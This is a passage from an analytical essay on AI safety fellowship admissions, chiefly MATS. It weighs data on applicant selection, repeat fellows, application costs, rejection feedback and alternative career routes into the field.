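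Sharing the field's outlook mattered more. MATS asked applicants to order a list of AI risks and scored their answers against its own preferred order. Streams ranked 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth for agreement and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. A defender would say that a safety programme should prefer people who understand which risks are serious, while a critic would say that MATS is screening for agreement and that a capable person from another field might well order the risks differently. The data don't settle this, because MATS hasn't shown that agreement predicts better research.

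Men and women pass the mentors' bar at about the same rate. According to MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, 8.3% of men and 7.0% of women passed in 2026, while women had the higher rate in two of the three earlier rounds. Across all four rounds, 8.2% of 2,376 men and 7.8% of 989 women passed, a difference well within the margin of error of about two points. However, more than a third of the 2026 applicants are missing from these figures, and the data on race are too sparse to use. The pass rates also leave out people who never applied. Women made up 32% of the men and women in the 2026 data, up from 25% in cohort 7.

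*My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026) is a first-person account by an applicant who got in with no connections in AI safety. The applicant had just finished a degree in mathematics and computer science, had no machine-learning experience on the CV, and scored 435 out of 600 on the coding test, apparently near the bottom. Eight of nine streams rejected the applicant, as did Astra and OpenAI's own fellowship, but the ninth stream, run by OpenAI's safety team, accepted them.

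The applicant was only partly an outsider, since the CV also included three papers, one of them written with a well-known mathematician, and an internship at a large technology company. MATS seems willing to take people from outside AI safety who have already succeeded at something similar. The odds are probably much worse for someone who has neither connections nor a record like that.

### People who do several fellowships

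If the same people keep winning places, fewer are left for newcomers. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is the best source on this. Clay went through the profiles of 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes, including MATS, GovAI, ERA:AI, Pivotal and PIBBSS, and recorded which other fellowships they had done.

| Programme | Fellows | Did another before | Did another after |
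|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA:AI | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |

139 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. About seven in eight people hadn't done one before the programme they were sampled from, so an earlier fellowship is not a requirement. ERA:AI seems to lead to other programmes more often, while MATS tends to come last. Thirteen people had done both MATS and SPAR, and nine had done both MATS and AI Safety Camp.

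The 139 people took at least 139 places beyond their first, or about 18% of all the places held by the 647 people. If each person could have only one place, some of those extra places would have gone to new people. But the new people might have been weaker, and some fellows may need six months of supervised research rather than three. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* (2026) lists Jazon Szabo, who has a doctorate in alignment and had already done both LASR Labs and MATS. He needed a first credential much less than most applicants, though he may have wanted the time, the funding or a particular project.

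The dataset has important gaps. Clay used AI tools to extract some of the data, and people leave things off their profiles. The sample includes current fellows, who haven't had time to do another programme, so 11.1% is probably too low. Most importantly, it leaves out applicants who were turned away. An earlier fellowship gave applicants no advantage if 12.4% of them had also done one, but a large advantage if only 3% had.

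### Time, money and visas

Applying takes a lot of unpaid work. Yeedrag's seven applications took about 60 hours, including 22 for MATS. The successful applicant to MATS's autumn 2026 round spent between 35 and 40 hours on that programme alone, mostly writing 4,500 words for nine streams. MATS limits the waste by keeping the first form short and asking only those who advance for more. Still, 804 people reached the streams in summer 2026, and 678 of them got no offer. If each of those 678 spent 20 hours applying, they spent about 13,600 hours in total, or nearly seven years of full-time work.

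Not all of that time is wasted, because applicants read papers and develop ideas, but students can find the time more easily than people with jobs. MATS allowed about a week for the tests and stream applications in its autumn round. In *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, a former fellow who applied to seven programmes complains that they tend to set their deadlines for the same weekend. A good applicant with a full-time job then has to skip some applications or do them badly. The software that monitors people during online tests also cancelled one of the former fellow's sessions without explanation, and only a private screen recording saved the application.

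Taking up a place can be harder still. The same author gave up a job and a flat in South Africa after getting into MATS. MATS pays enough to live on while it lasts, but it doesn't guarantee a job afterwards, and someone with children or a mortgage may reasonably refuse the risk. Remote programmes avoid the move, but on yeedrag's list of 13 programmes, all the in-person ones pay and none of the online ones do. Anthropic is a partial exception, since its fellows can work remotely. People who can't relocate are therefore mostly left with unpaid programmes, which suit those with savings or a partner's income. Three of the professionals interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* could afford the switch themselves but knew others who couldn't.

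Visas and other formal requirements keep some people out regardless of ability, and a fellowship can't remove these barriers. Anthropic takes only fellows who already have the right to work in one of three countries. Policy work is stricter in some ways, because many jobs are in Washington or Brussels. Żurek notes that government posts can also require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree.

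These barriers are better evidence of gatekeeping than the figures on referees. MATS may learn something about an applicant's research from a referee at a safety organisation, but not from whether the applicant has a free weekend or an American passport.

### What happens after a rejection

Most programmes give rejected applicants very little feedback, though after hours of assessment they could say how close each one came. Seven of the people interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* raised this problem. Without feedback, applicants can't tell whether they need more skill, a different stream or just another try, so strong ones may give up needlessly and weak ones may spend years reapplying.

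Some rejections are mistakes. SPAR first told yeedrag that no project had accepted them. Two mentors who had held interviews then got in touch, surprised that their candidate wasn't on the list, and SPAR's organisers corrected the error. If the mentors hadn't followed up, the rejection would have stood. CHAI accidentally invited all its summer internship applicants to the second round, then sent two rejections to those who hadn't made it.

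Fellowships can improve their rejection letters with little effort. ML4Good has seven versions of its letter, so that an overqualified person gets different advice from someone who narrowly missed out. *AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons*, written by someone who runs a fellowship in Lisbon, draws on letters from 26 organisations and includes two templates for others to copy.

The former fellow from South Africa makes a more ambitious proposal. Programmes often tell rejected applicants that they were impressed, and when this is true they could write a letter explaining what was strong, what was weak and why there was no place. The applicant could send it to the next programme, which could skip its own early rounds if it trusted the letter. This would give people who narrowly miss a place a credential of sorts, and weaken the premise that rejected applicants have nothing to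 show for applying. Programmes would have to write the letters honestly and sparingly, since a letter given to everyone would not help other programmes choose between applicants. MATS could start with the 63 people on its waiting list.

### Whether mentors choose the wrong people

Critics also argue about the kind of person fellowships keep out. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd suggested that the field could grow quickly because programmes like MATS could keep their standards high. A critic who hires for Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in the field, replied in a comment that this doesn't work because, as more people want to get in, more of them learn to imitate whatever the selectors look for. The critic thought the typical MATS fellow had got steadily worse over the last few cohorts, and that half of the fellows could no longer explain why AI might threaten human survival.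 The critic added that fellows might be better at machine learning but contributed less.

Kidd answered that the acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, and that mentors' ratings, coding scores and placements had all improved. He thought the claim about half the fellows was wrong. He said MATS now had more mentors doing experiments and fewer doing theory, so fellows spent more time on experiments and less on strategy documents.

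The critic was right that the acceptance rate isn't evidence either way, because it would fall whether applicants were getting better or just learning to look better. The critic also suspected that ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted machine-learning skill and little else. Kidd agreed and called this "a feature, not a bug". He argued that even the mentors the critic admired mostly look for research ability and think people can learn strategy on the job.

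Average ratings stayed flat from cohort 6 to cohort 9, with neither the rise that Kidd described nor any visible decline, which weakens both Kidd's case and the critic's. The flat ratings wouldn't reassure the critic, since a mentor who wants a good engineer will rate one highly even if that engineer doesn't care about the risks. But the streams prefer applicants who share MATS's view of the risks, which suggests that fellows do care about them, unless applicants have learned to give the right answer.

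A MATS mentor in the same discussion worried instead about depth. Most projects at a recent poster session looked shallow to him, and few fellows seemed to want to understand deeply how intelligence works. He blamed incentives, because a mentor may want a fellow to spend three months thinking, but the fellow needs something to show an employer. For his next cohort, he had picked people who would be happy to think without producing anything obvious. An applicant with no doctorate and no coding skills wrote that such mentors had been very hard to find.

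This version of the complaint seems the most convincing, because it follows from using fellowships as a credential. Employers want evidence that is quick to read, so fellows choose projects that will produce a paper, and mentors choose fellows who can write one in twelve weeks. Someone whose best idea would take two years looks unproductive at every stage. MATS may still be choosing well for the jobs that exist, since labs want people who can run experiments and many MATS mentors work at labs. Kidd expected mentors to value strategic thinking more as AI takes over some of the experimental work.

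Fellowships also miss people whose skills aren't in research. Żurek points out that the field struggles to hire experienced operations staff and people to run programmes, yet most fellowships select for research. A good manager can't easily get a fellowship that would teach her about the field, or a job in it without one. Losing her may hurt the field more than losing another junior researcher, because supervisors and organisers are scarcer.

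### Other ways in

The argument depends most on the claim that rejected applicants have no other way to be judged, which isn't strictly true. Apollo Research and METR test applicants directly and require neither a degree nor a fellowship. Anyone can also do research and publish it. *Honest take on AI safety programs* is by someone whom almost every programme had rejected. A test task from a SPAR mentor who rejected them grew into a paper at a NeurIPS workshop, and reading for another application led to a paper at a workshop of ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. Workshops are easier to get into than the main conferences, and the author was still applying for fellowships, but a hiring manager can read those papers just as she can a fellow's.

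Open programmes are another route. SPAR accepted about 18% of applicants in autumn 2025, by yeedrag's account. In the discussion *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, a former participant said that MATS could not have replaced the camp for them, and pointed out that the camp tries to work without established mentors, who are one of the field's main shortages. The people in Clay's data who moved between these programmes and MATS suggest that the open ones can lead to further opportunities, but they are much weaker evidence about a typical participant, because Clay counted only those who got in.

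Some people stop applying and start something of their own. Of the professionals interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety*, five had turned to independent projects and three were considering it. This may suit people with decades of experience, but it is riskier for newcomers, as another commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* warned. Founders constantly have to make hard judgements, usually with no mentor and little feedback when they get them wrong. It is strange to expect this of someone whom programmes have just judged not ready for supervised research.

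Seven of the interviewed professionals had reached a point where carrying on no longer seemed sustainable, and people who had been through transition programmes said a meaningful number of their classmates had given up. Some may have been unsuited to the work, and others may have been excellent. Nobody tracks rejected applicants, so it is impossible to say how many capable people the field has lost this way.

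Fellowships do turn away capable people, and some of them probably never find another way in. But fellowships may not cause that loss, since an employer with too few supervisors would turn many of the same people down anyway. The most useful missing figure is the share of recent junior hires at safety organisations who had never done a fellowship, which each organisation could count in an afternoon. If it were a third, a rejection would be a setback, but if it were one in fifty, fellowships would be very close to compulsory in practice.
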